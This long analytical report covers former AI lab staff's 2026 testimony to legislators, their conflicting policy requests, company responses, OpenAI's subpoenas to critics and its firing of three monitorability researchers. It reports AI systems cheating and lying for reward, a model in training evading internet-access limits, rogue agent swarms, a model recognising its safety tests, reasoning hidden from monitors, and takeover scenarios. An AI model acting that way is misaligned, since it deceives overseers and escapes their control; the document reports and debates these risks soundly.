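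OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson had worked on the company's safety team, so he was closer to the work he criticised than Coxon was to Anthropic's. His complaint about launches matches what Saunders told the Senate in 2024, though they left more than two years apart.

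### The New York City Council hearing

On October 5 the New York City Council heard from 14 panels of speakers. Coxon testified in person, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, joined remotely. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also sent representatives, whereas in the Senate former staff and companies had not appeared at the same hearing.

Coxon told the council that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control", and that this "could end in human extinction". He said companies ran on a start-up mindset that "works for a photo sharing app" but not for a technology this powerful. According to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, he said developers could not keep models from forming their own goals and lacked safeguards to stop models from acting on them. He asked for a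 slowdown in frontier AI development to give researchers time to solve these problems.

Turner said that "we are racing to build and grow our own adversary here at home", meaning misaligned AI. The phrase was well suited to politicians who worry about China, because it replaces the foreign rival with a domestic one. Dugan's Wall Street Journal report gives little of Turner's reasoning. The other former staff who testified that day had worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, so Turner's testimony added a third company.

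The warnings of that autumn sounded alike but were about different events over different periods.

| Speaker | What might happen | By when | Chance given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, interview in September | AI out of control | End of 2027 | "Could" |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Marks | Extinction or something similarly bad | Next few years | "Could" |
| Kokotajlo, Senate | Companies automate AI research | End of 2028 | About 50% |
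| Hobbhahn, Senate | Fully automated AI researchers | Within two years | "Could" |
| Coxon, City Council | Humanity loses control of AI | No date | More likely than not |

The estimate Coxon gave the council is the highest probability of disaster in the table, but it has no date and applies to loss of control. He did not say that extinction was more likely than not. The estimate also assumes that the companies continue as they are, which he was there to prevent.

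Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked the companies to "quantify the risk" of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she did not know. She said it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She added that OpenAI should not train a model unless the company could make an extremely strong case that people would keep control of it. Boston 25 News reported that Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

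Dwyer's answer was stricter than Menin acknowledged. If OpenAI really won't train a model without an extremely strong case that it can control the model, then a 1% risk should stop the training run. But she did not say who would judge whether the case is strong enough. She also refused to estimate the risk, which makes the rule hard to apply, since nobody can tell whether a risk is acceptably small without some idea of its size. Hubinger's estimate was public by then. If it were right and applied to OpenAI as well, Dwyer's standard would rule out much of what both companies were doing.

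Menin also asked why the public should accept Altman's remark to Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable, but that people should get the technology so they could benefit from it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta said they supported guardrails such as outside evaluators. When Menin brought up the researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, Dwyer said she had not been involved in the decision.

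The council was already considering several bills, including one to reward whistleblowers. Others would create a city-run kill switch, make companies disclose information about their AI tools and require third-party approval for AI systems used in the city. Menin thought the bills could become a national model. A city has little power over how a company in San Francisco trains an AI model, though it can set conditions for the systems that its own agencies and businesses use.

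### Parliaments outside the United States

American legislators have heard from former lab staff much more often than legislators elsewhere. The best-known testimony abroad by a former employee of a company that now trains frontier models came from Frances Haugen, who had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team. After copying thousands of internal documents, she testified to a British parliamentary committee in October 2021 and to the European Parliament the following month. She spoke about how Facebook's algorithms spread harmful posts, not about general-purpose AI. No former employee of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has made a comparable impression on a parliament outside the United States with evidence about frontier models, although many of the companies' users live there.

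### Coxon after the hearings

In November, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, Coxon gave a more specific reason for leaving. He said one slide in the company's investor presentation showed something that had been an important factor in his decision. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) describes the slide, which plots Anthropic's "compute multiplier" for pretraining from July 2024 to October 2026. Tom Brown, a co-founder, told investors that a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the computing power, and that successive multipliers build on one another.

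The chart's vertical axis is logarithmic, so a multiplier that doubled every year would appear as a straight line. The line on the slide bends upward, which means each doubling takes less time than the last. Coxon concluded that algorithms were improving at an accelerating rate and that Anthropic could already retrain its Mythos model with a fraction of the original computing power. He thought the work of finding these improvements was close to being automated, but he acknowledged that the chart does not strictly imply an intelligence explosion from better software alone.

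The chart's axis has no figures, so readers can see the bend but not the size of the gains. A bigger problem is that, according to a footnote, the placement of the points is only illustrative and based on internal approximations. Omar Khattab of MIT thought this left the chart without content. A former Anthropic engineer known as Thariq replied that the footnote was standard legal wording and that people should take the chart seriously. Lawyers add such wording to both careful and loose charts, so the footnote doesn't show which kind this is. Coxon presumably could settle the question, since he worked on pretraining, but he said he would respect his confidentiality agreement and could not discuss the absolute figures. Anthropic did not comment, and one news site could not independently confirm where the slide came from.

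His shares also became an issue that month. He had told Mills that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he still held equity in OpenAI, which planned to list in 2027. At Stanford on November 9 the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why he had not given it up. "I like money, bro," he answered, agreeing that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. After people mocked him online, he pledged to give everything the shares earn to AI safety organisations (The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026)). The pledge matters less than the equity Kokotajlo risked, because Coxon has not named the recipients or said how much he owns, and nobody can check whether he has kept it until he sells. At Stanford he also said that he was not sure leaving had been the right decision and that he might go back to a lab.

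Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 after a sale that valued it at $1.5 trillion. Coxon spoke to protesters outside its headquarters that day. He accused the company of planning to try to have its models build their successors as early as 2027, and said it should refuse to let them. "It's a political problem now, not a technical problem," he told the news agency AFP. He intended to work for a nonprofit, but not on technical safety research, because he thought there was no longer enough time for it.

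Neither hearing clearly led to a decision. By mid-November OpenAI was hosting outside evaluators, whom the blogger Zvi called "somewhat embedded", but Altman had backed that idea before the Senate hearing. Kokotajlo had told the senators that they would know companies were slowing down when progress towards automated research slowed too. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new flagship models by November 19, and by the end of the month Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, sooner than he had told the Senate less than two months earlier.

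The select committee is Congress's most likely response to the alarm Coxon raised. In September, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to support it, and some members worried that it would take work from existing committees. Most of the people Solender spoke to thought it had a decent chance if Democrats won the House, which they did in November. They can create it once the new Congress meets in January 2027.

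## What former employees ask governments to do

If the new Congress sets up a select committee on AI in 2027, it will probably call former lab employees as witnesses, and they will give it conflicting advice. Jacob Coxon wants the labs to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to reach superintelligence before China does. Timnit Gebru thinks talk of superintelligence mostly helps the companies. Former insiders disagree about most of what a legislator would have to decide, though news reports often treat them as a single camp.

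| Person | Former employer, year of leaving | Main worry | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Google, 2020 | Exploited workers, biased systems and concentrated power | Hold companies liable under existing laws |
| Margaret Mitchell | Google, 2021 | Systems that act before anyone has tested them properly | Testing for specific uses, and reliable human control of agents |
| William Saunders | OpenAI, 2024 | A catastrophe from AGI that companies have not prepared for | Outside testing and protection for staff who give warnings |
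| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, 2024 | An authoritarian state that builds or steals superintelligence first | A government AGI project and much tighter security |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | AI systems that build their own successors and deceive people | Transparency and less automated research now; a US–China agreement later |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, 2024 | Safety claims that nobody outside can check | Independent audits of every frontier lab |
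| Yann LeCun | Meta, 2025 | Rules that stifle open research | Regulate products and leave research alone |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, 2026 | Advertising that exploits what people tell chatbots | Independent control over the use of conversations |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, 2026 | A race that ends in loss of control or extinction | A slowdown in frontier development |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, 2026 | Trial and error with dangerous systems | Safety methods from nuclear power and aviation |

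LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, is probably the best-known former lab employee who opposes new rules for AI developers. He spoke against SB 1047 in 2024, and he doubts that language models will ever reach human-level intelligence. His start-up is pursuing a different method, so he benefits if investors share that doubt.

Gebru and LeCun both accuse labs of using fear to capture their regulators. Gebru thinks the labs will end up policing themselves, while LeCun thinks they will get strict rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, which would eliminate openly available models. SB 53 is some evidence against LeCun's prediction, because its heaviest duties apply only to large developers.

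They also disagree about speed. Coxon and Kokotajlo want frontier development to slow now. Aschenbrenner wants the US to move fast now so that it has time to spare when the dangerous stage arrives. Saunders asked the Senate for stricter requirements only on systems that had failed safety tests. Gebru and Mitchell object to the goal itself and would rather developers built narrower systems, so a pause followed by the same kind of AI would not satisfy them.

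Aschenbrenner sees China as a rival to beat, while Kokotajlo sees it as a potential treaty partner. Gebru objects to treating AI as a national security issue. Hitzig's resignation essay does not mention China, since advertisers could manipulate American users regardless of what China did.

Robinson asks governments for very little. He agreed that the companies were not careful enough, but wrote that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws", according to Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. Mediafax's *Un responsabil cu siguranța de la OpenAI a demisionat* reports that he also wanted a "new science" of keeping powerful systems under control when they work alone. He had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches (NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*), so he knew what written rules could achieve.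 The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa relays one of his examples from the summer of 2026, in which a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to stop the model automatically, as it should have.

Congress can make a careful culture more likely, though it can't legislate one. American aviation regulators, for example, generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own accidental mistakes, and an AI law could do the same for engineers.

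### Zoë Hitzig on advertising

Hitzig spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, where she helped shape how the company built and priced its models. She resigned in February 2026, the week it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted, she wrote that advertising is not wrong in itself and can pay for access to an expensive product. But people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had "no ulterior agenda", and she worried that advertisers could use this record to manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent.

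OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and away from sensitive subjects such as mental health. Advertisers would see overall results but no individual's data, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, argued that OpenAI's mission was for the benefit of humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026)).

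Hitzig accepted the point about access and expected the first advertisements to follow the rules. She thought later ones would not, because the company was building a business that gave it strong reasons to break them. Her main precedent was Facebook, which once let users vote on policy changes and then stopped. Her forecast is plausible given those incentives, but she did not claim to have seen a plan to weaken the promises. She also relied on press reports for the claim that OpenAI was already trying to maximise daily users.

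Hitzig proposed three alternatives. Businesses that use AI for work people once did could pay a surcharge to keep the service cheap for everyone else, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund for rural and poor households. If OpenAI kept the advertising, a board of independent experts and users' representatives could make binding decisions about conversation data. She cited the German law that gives workers up to half the seats on large companies' supervisory boards. Alternatively, a trust or cooperative could hold the data, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does for its members' health records.

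She does not say in her essay that governments should impose any of this, but the surcharge would hardly work unless they did. If only OpenAI charged it, a property website could move its work to a cheaper competitor. The cooperative would be hard to run for ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, most of whom would never vote. The board with binding powers seems the most practical of her ideas, and it could start with one company.

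### Paul Christiano's return to OpenAI

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, where he worked from 2017 to 2021. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and was head of safety at the US government's AI institute. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined Zico Kolter's Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

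The next day he wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He also said he joined because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

Christiano explained his fears in three public lectures in Toronto in November, speaking only for himself. He argued that training rewards models for high scores, and that they increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. According to 80,000 Hours' introduction to the lectures, Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover. But the agents did not see people as obstacles, and they were not trying to take full control.

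He also expects progress to speed up sharply. He thinks that if AI fully automated AI research, six months might bring more algorithmic progress than all the years since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He cited mathematics as a precedent, saying AI had produced more advances there in October 2026 than the previous decade had. He conceded that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

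Governments might find it hard to shut down a dangerous AI, which could recruit human allies or set its opponents against one another. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the expert's warning that an ordinary person might not know whether AI, a government or a technology company had caused the trouble.

In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if the labs do not slow down. He told the Toronto audience that building AI in the fastest and easiest way would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". Multiplying the two gives roughly 17%, which is consistent with his remark to Patel that the risk over the next year would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. This match does not independently confirm the estimate,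 because all the numbers are his, and he told his audience that any such figure is subjective.

In a 2023 interview with Patel, Christiano gave only a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi observes that the danger Christiano describes is close to what he would have described a decade ago, apart from the timing. Recent events seem to have changed when Christiano expects the danger much more than how he explains it.

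Christiano wants developers to share evidence about risks and safeguards and to agree on common safety standards, with governments coordinating at home and abroad. His most demanding proposal is that the labs stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He wants them to slow down now so that they can still stop later, when a lab is close to superintelligence and sees signs of trouble. He thinks stopping will matter most then, but a lab that stops will gain little if spies can steal its model and finish the work elsewhere.

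Such a pause would be hard to police. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but they could miss a better algorithm, which may begin with a small experiment or a conversation. Kokotajlo's proposal to limit the computing power that labs use for AI research is easier to check, though it would also slow useful work.

### Present harms and extinction

An Anthropic safeguards researcher resigned in the same week as Hitzig and gave a much vaguer warning. Gizmodo preferred Hitzig's because it concerned "something real and imminent". Legislators have good reason to act first on dangers like the one she described, since they can already write a rule about advertising data. But a warning can be vague because the danger is new, so vagueness alone does not show that the danger is small.

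People who put extinction first usually argue from its scale. If AI had only a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would still be about eight million deaths. Gebru's side can reply that nobody knows how to measure that chance, so people could use the calculation to justify almost any policy. Christiano conceded part of this when he told his audience that nobody could estimate the chance from a model or a set of comparable events.

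Liability, the remedy Gebru proposes, works less well against the AI takeover that Coxon fears. It makes companies pay after they cause harm, which gives them a reason to be careful. But it cannot compensate anyone after a successful takeover, and the threat of a lawsuit gives no extra reason for caution to a company that expects a takeover to destroy it anyway.

Governments can in principle deal with both kinds of harm, but in practice one may crowd out the other. Miranda Bogen, who led responsible AI strategy at Meta and now works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, co-wrote a September 2026 paper warning that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). SB 53 supports her concern, because its clause on dangers that break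 no law covers only catastrophes. The clause would not cover manipulative advertising or Allan Brooks's delusion. Brundage's audits would cover social harms and misuse.

### Racing ahead and slowing together

Aschenbrenner and Christiano both think Chinese spies could take an American lab's most important work. Aschenbrenner wants to secure the labs while they race. Christiano doubts that the American lead will last until it is needed. If American labs are seven months ahead, as Kokotajlo's group estimated, they can spend up to seven months on safety and still finish first, but they lose that time if spies copy the model.

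Christiano has the stronger argument as long as security stays as poor as both men believe it is. But his pause would use up the same lead, because China would probably catch up if American labs stopped improving their algorithms for seven months and Chinese labs carried on. The pause would therefore have to be short or include China. Kokotajlo has done more to plan for an agreement with China, but he offers less guidance on what a government should do if China refuses.

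Most of those who want a slowdown think only governments can arrange one. Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) that each week of delay lets competitors win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. According to Inc. Russia, Sam Altman has raised another problem, that a joint slowdown could look like collusion between the leading labs. A law binding every company at once would largely solve both problems within one country.

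Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reed that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough, including the labs' chief executives and the leaders of a couple of countries. He also complained that the chief executives would consider only steps their competitors took too. A group that small could reach an agreement more easily than a large one, but it would still need inspectors to make sure nobody was cheating.

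### Leaving and taking a seat inside

Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it was taking part in a reckless race. Christiano joined OpenAI's board while saying much the same about the industry. The Ukrainian news outlet Channel 24 asked why people who believe their company's products might destroy humanity don't put all their effort into preventing that.

Unlike Coxon, Christiano sits on a committee that can hold back a model's release. He may also see evidence that OpenAI would never show a journalist. But the committee depends on OpenAI for that evidence, and Christiano has no vote on its board. A well-known critic can also make a company look safer than it is by joining it.

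His lectures show that his seat on OpenAI's board has not stopped him from warning about AI in general. He would find it harder to criticise a particular OpenAI decision, because directors have to keep the board's business confidential. Unlike an outside critic, a safety-minded director has the power to block a release but cannot freely publish objections to it.

Christiano asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Researchers found safety problems in internal tests of a new model, and OpenAI shelved it a few weeks after he joined, but Mediafax's report does not mention the committee. Outsiders will have a better test when the committee wants to stop a model that the executives want to release.

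### Requests they share

Nearly all the former employees who want new rules ask for transparency, but about different things. Gebru wants to know what data companies train on. Hitzig wants users to know what companies do with their conversations. Kokotajlo wants a full account of the rogue agent swarms at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner wants the labs to publish less of their research, because China can read it too. A single law could require all three disclosures and still protect research secrets, but a legislator who heard these requests as one general demand for transparency could easily write a law that requires only one of the disclosures.

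Outside checks have broader support. Saunders, Mitchell, Brundage and Kokotajlo all want them, and some of the companies now do too. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, which would place outside evaluators inside the labs, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas.

Bogen says outside testers cannot change how companies behave unless governments have other tools as well. Rodriguez gives the launch of GPT-6 Astra as an example. The model recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether it was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. Coxon and Kokotajlo would presumably want an inconclusive result like this to stop a launch, and LeCun presumably would not. Former staff who support audits would have to settle that disagreement before their shared support could lead to a law with much force.

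Former employees agree more firmly on protecting staff who speak out. Gebru called for whistleblower protection soon after she lost her job, and Saunders and Mitchell both asked the Senate for it. Staff still need it. In a November 2026 summary, 80,000 Hours (2026) accused Anthropic, OpenAI and Google of "dubious firings, and fresh clauses gagging staff".

People can support whistleblower protection without agreeing about which danger is greatest, since the same law can cover an engineer who finds bias and one who finds a deceptive model. They would probably disagree about how serious a danger must be before the law protects people who report it. A high threshold like California's suits people who fear catastrophe but excludes most of what worries Gebru. Even a low threshold would have done little for Hitzig, who warned about incentives and had no specific danger to report.

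## How the companies answer

Companies rarely answer a former employee's criticism point by point. Some replies address the criticism, and others address the critic's exit, new employer or funding. A reply to the criticism itself would still work if a stranger had made the same claim. OpenAI answered the April 2025 letter against its conversion partly by pointing out that some of its former employees now worked at Anthropic. Law professors had also signed the letter, and this point did not apply to them.

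| Response | Example | Claim or speaker? | Did practice change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assurance | OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security | The claim, but vaguely | Sometimes |
| Different account of the exit | Google said that Timnit Gebru had resigned | The speaker | No |
| "Out of date" or "not in the room" | OpenAI said that Allan Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT | The claim, if the company shows what has changed | Any change comes before the reply |
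| Attack on motive or funding | OpenAI said that its critics echoed competitors who would gain from its downfall | The speaker | No |
| Legal pressure | OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity | The speaker | Only after the press exposed the terms |
| Partial concession | OpenAI left its nonprofit in control in 2025 | The claim | Yes, but less than critics wanted |
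| Open agreement | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said that Jacob Coxon was correct | The claim | Partly; Anthropic let in outside evaluators but kept building new models |

Companies can also publish evidence that a critic is wrong, but they rarely do. Google came closest in 2021, when its researchers recalculated an emissions estimate that Gebru and her co-authors had cited and showed it was far too high.

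General assurances are hard to judge because they often repeat old promises. In August 2024 Sam Altman said on X that OpenAI would devote 20% of its computing power to safety. The financial site CapEdge noted that the company had first promised this to its Superalignment team, which no longer existed. An assurance is more useful when it comes with a result. In *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its new monitors, run on a replay of the Hugging Face attack, flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. But engineers who know what an attack looked like can tune a monitor to catch it, so a test on an unfamiliar incident would have been more convincing.

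A company may correctly dispute a former employee's account of why they left without answering their criticism. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that a safety executive whom OpenAI fired for alleged discrimination had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. Even if OpenAI was right about her conduct, her conduct had no bearing on whether the erotica was safe to release.

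Open agreement is the oddest response, because the critic has apparently won the argument. Hubinger and Paul Christiano, who criticised the industry after joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, each spoke for himself, so neither committed a company to anything. In November 2026 more than two dozen sources told Axios that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. In that reply Anthropic accepted the premise, and arguably made the danger sound worse, but didn't say what would make it stop.

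Companies have made their clearest concessions when others had documents or legal power. OpenAI gave up its lifetime ban on criticism after Vox published the contracts, and it changed its restructuring plan while two attorneys general were reviewing it. Wiblin says public criticism also works because companies fear that their own staff will see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need.

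### What a company can't easily say

Some of the companies' reticence is reasonable. A lab's methods are valuable to competitors and foreign spies, and a detailed rebuttal may reveal a secret that the critic was careful to protect. Anthropic showed the same concern in October 2026, when it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems but told employees not to share certain kinds of information with them, including the designs of its models.

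Former employees also can't know what happened after they left. William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024, and the company hired a new chief information security officer that October. Only OpenAI could say what had improved in between. But a company that says a critic is out of date can usually explain what changed and when without revealing anything sensitive. OpenAI gave neither detail when it told a reporter that ChatGPT now handles distressed users better than it did when Brooks used it.

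Personnel matters are more difficult. A company that publishes detailed accusations against a named person risks a defamation suit and may have to expose other employees who gave evidence. Silence can therefore protect the critic as well as the company. But when a company accuses someone in public and then cites privacy as its reason for withholding the details, the accused person can't rebut the charge.

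### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In August 2025, while fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI began sending subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. At least seven said they received one, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, received two, one for the organisation and one for himself. In a post that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin said a sheriff's deputy knocked on his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

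On the evening of August 19, a man brought legal documents to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. The group had produced *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's history (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

In the subpoenas that reporters saw, OpenAI asked for information about donors and for every communication that mentioned Musk, Meta or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said OpenAI also wanted all his private communications about SB 53, which Encode was co-sponsoring. Johnston later said the company had asked him for the name of every former employee the Midas Project had spoken to, and what the group had said to them.

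News reports named no former OpenAI employee among the subpoena recipients, but the demand Johnston described could have exposed former staff who had talked to the group in confidence.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were part of the company's defence against Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether critics who had recently become active were coordinating with him and who was paying them. He wrote on X that sending a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure and that the company was not suing Encode or Calvin. He said OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

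Kwon's explanation makes sense for some of the demands. OpenAI had countersued Musk, accusing him of a campaign to damage the company, so proof that he was secretly funding its critics would have been relevant. Encode had also filed a brief supporting Musk's request to halt the restructuring. But the six other groups had taken no part in the lawsuit, and Calvin's messages about an AI safety bill seem irrelevant to whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust.

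Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation all denied taking money from Musk. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI so if it had asked, and that his criticism of xAI made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison", according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. He also said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the subpoena. Being refused insurance could matter more to an organisation with one employee than the outcome in court. Calvin called the lawsuit a pretext for intimidating critics. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small group would have had good reason to hesitate to criticise it again.

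Some OpenAI staff objected. Joshua Achiam, who then led the company's work on keeping to its mission, wrote on X that, possibly at the risk of his whole career, "this doesn't seem great". He kept his job and testified for the company at Musk's trial the following year. His case is some evidence for OpenAI's claim that it tolerates dissent, though he had not criticised a product or talked to outside investigators.

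It is unclear how much the groups handed over or whether a judge ever enforced the subpoenas. OpenAI won the case in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not depend on who had funded its critics. The company has published no evidence that Musk paid the three groups that denied receiving his money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* reported in 2026 that the subpoenas were still among the reasons nonprofit leaders were uneasy about the company.

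### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Journal article republished by Hindustan Times.

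The three had been trying to keep AI systems "monitorable", so that staff could still read the reasoning that models write out. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, co-written with Wang, that urged labs to preserve this ability. In summer 2026, workers at some AI companies were discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing down less. Balesni and several colleagues drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build systems that hide their reasoning from people.

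Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He then shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, who was chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, at the time. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. METR had also hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and the encrypted app Signal.

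On September 1 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused", but within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

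The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Managers told Korbak that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way, and told Balesni that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes the reason Wang reports harder to understand.

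### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano had joined the previous month. They denied leaking to The Information or exceeding their roles when talking to outsiders. They wrote that the company's handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), they also wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". Korbak could therefore have broken a rule before anyone had made it clear.

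They asked OpenAI to honour its promise to embed outside evaluators, to keep its models monitorable, and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and others.

OpenAI agreed with all three requests. In its reply the next day, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints in full, the company praised the researchers' contributions to safety and their willingness to challenge ideas. But it said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that it stood by its decision to fire them. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

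OpenAI first said that the three had violated policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. After the letter, it told TechCrunch that there had been a "pattern of misconduct". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. These statements are consistent, and they became more serious but not more specific. OpenAI has never said publicly what information the three mishandled, or that any of them was the source of The Information's story.

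### What each side has shown

Neither side has published documents that would settle the dispute. The researchers' detailed account includes claims that OpenAI could check against its own records, such as that Balesni had permission to speak to Greenblatt and that Wang asked to lose access to the inbox. OpenAI has not publicly contradicted either claim, which counts somewhat in the researchers' favour. But OpenAI says the real breach was something else, and outsiders can't rule that out. Neither side can use the disappearing messages to show whether there was a leak.

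Wiblin thought the reasons given for the firings looked like pretexts because they were weak and different for each person, even though the meetings took place at the same time. That is suspicious, but one leak investigation could easily have turned up different violations by people who worked closely together. Privacy explains why OpenAI would withhold details from the press, but not why, on the researchers' account, the company never told them in writing what they had mishandled. A lawyer might have advised against a written explanation because it could become evidence in a lawsuit.

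Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. He later said that part of him hoped the cause was only a botched investigation mixed with "paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI had little obvious reason to punish three people for wanting tools to slow AI development. More than a thousand lab employees had signed the July letter calling for such tools, and Altman endorsed the idea in September. Two of the three did stand out for their close contact with outside investigators.

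Their warning about a chilling effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's motive. Staff who hear that colleagues lost their jobs after talking to METR will probably be more careful with METR, even if those colleagues did break a rule. The evidence that this has happened is second-hand. Korbak says former colleagues told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. He wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also help a company punish a genuine leak.

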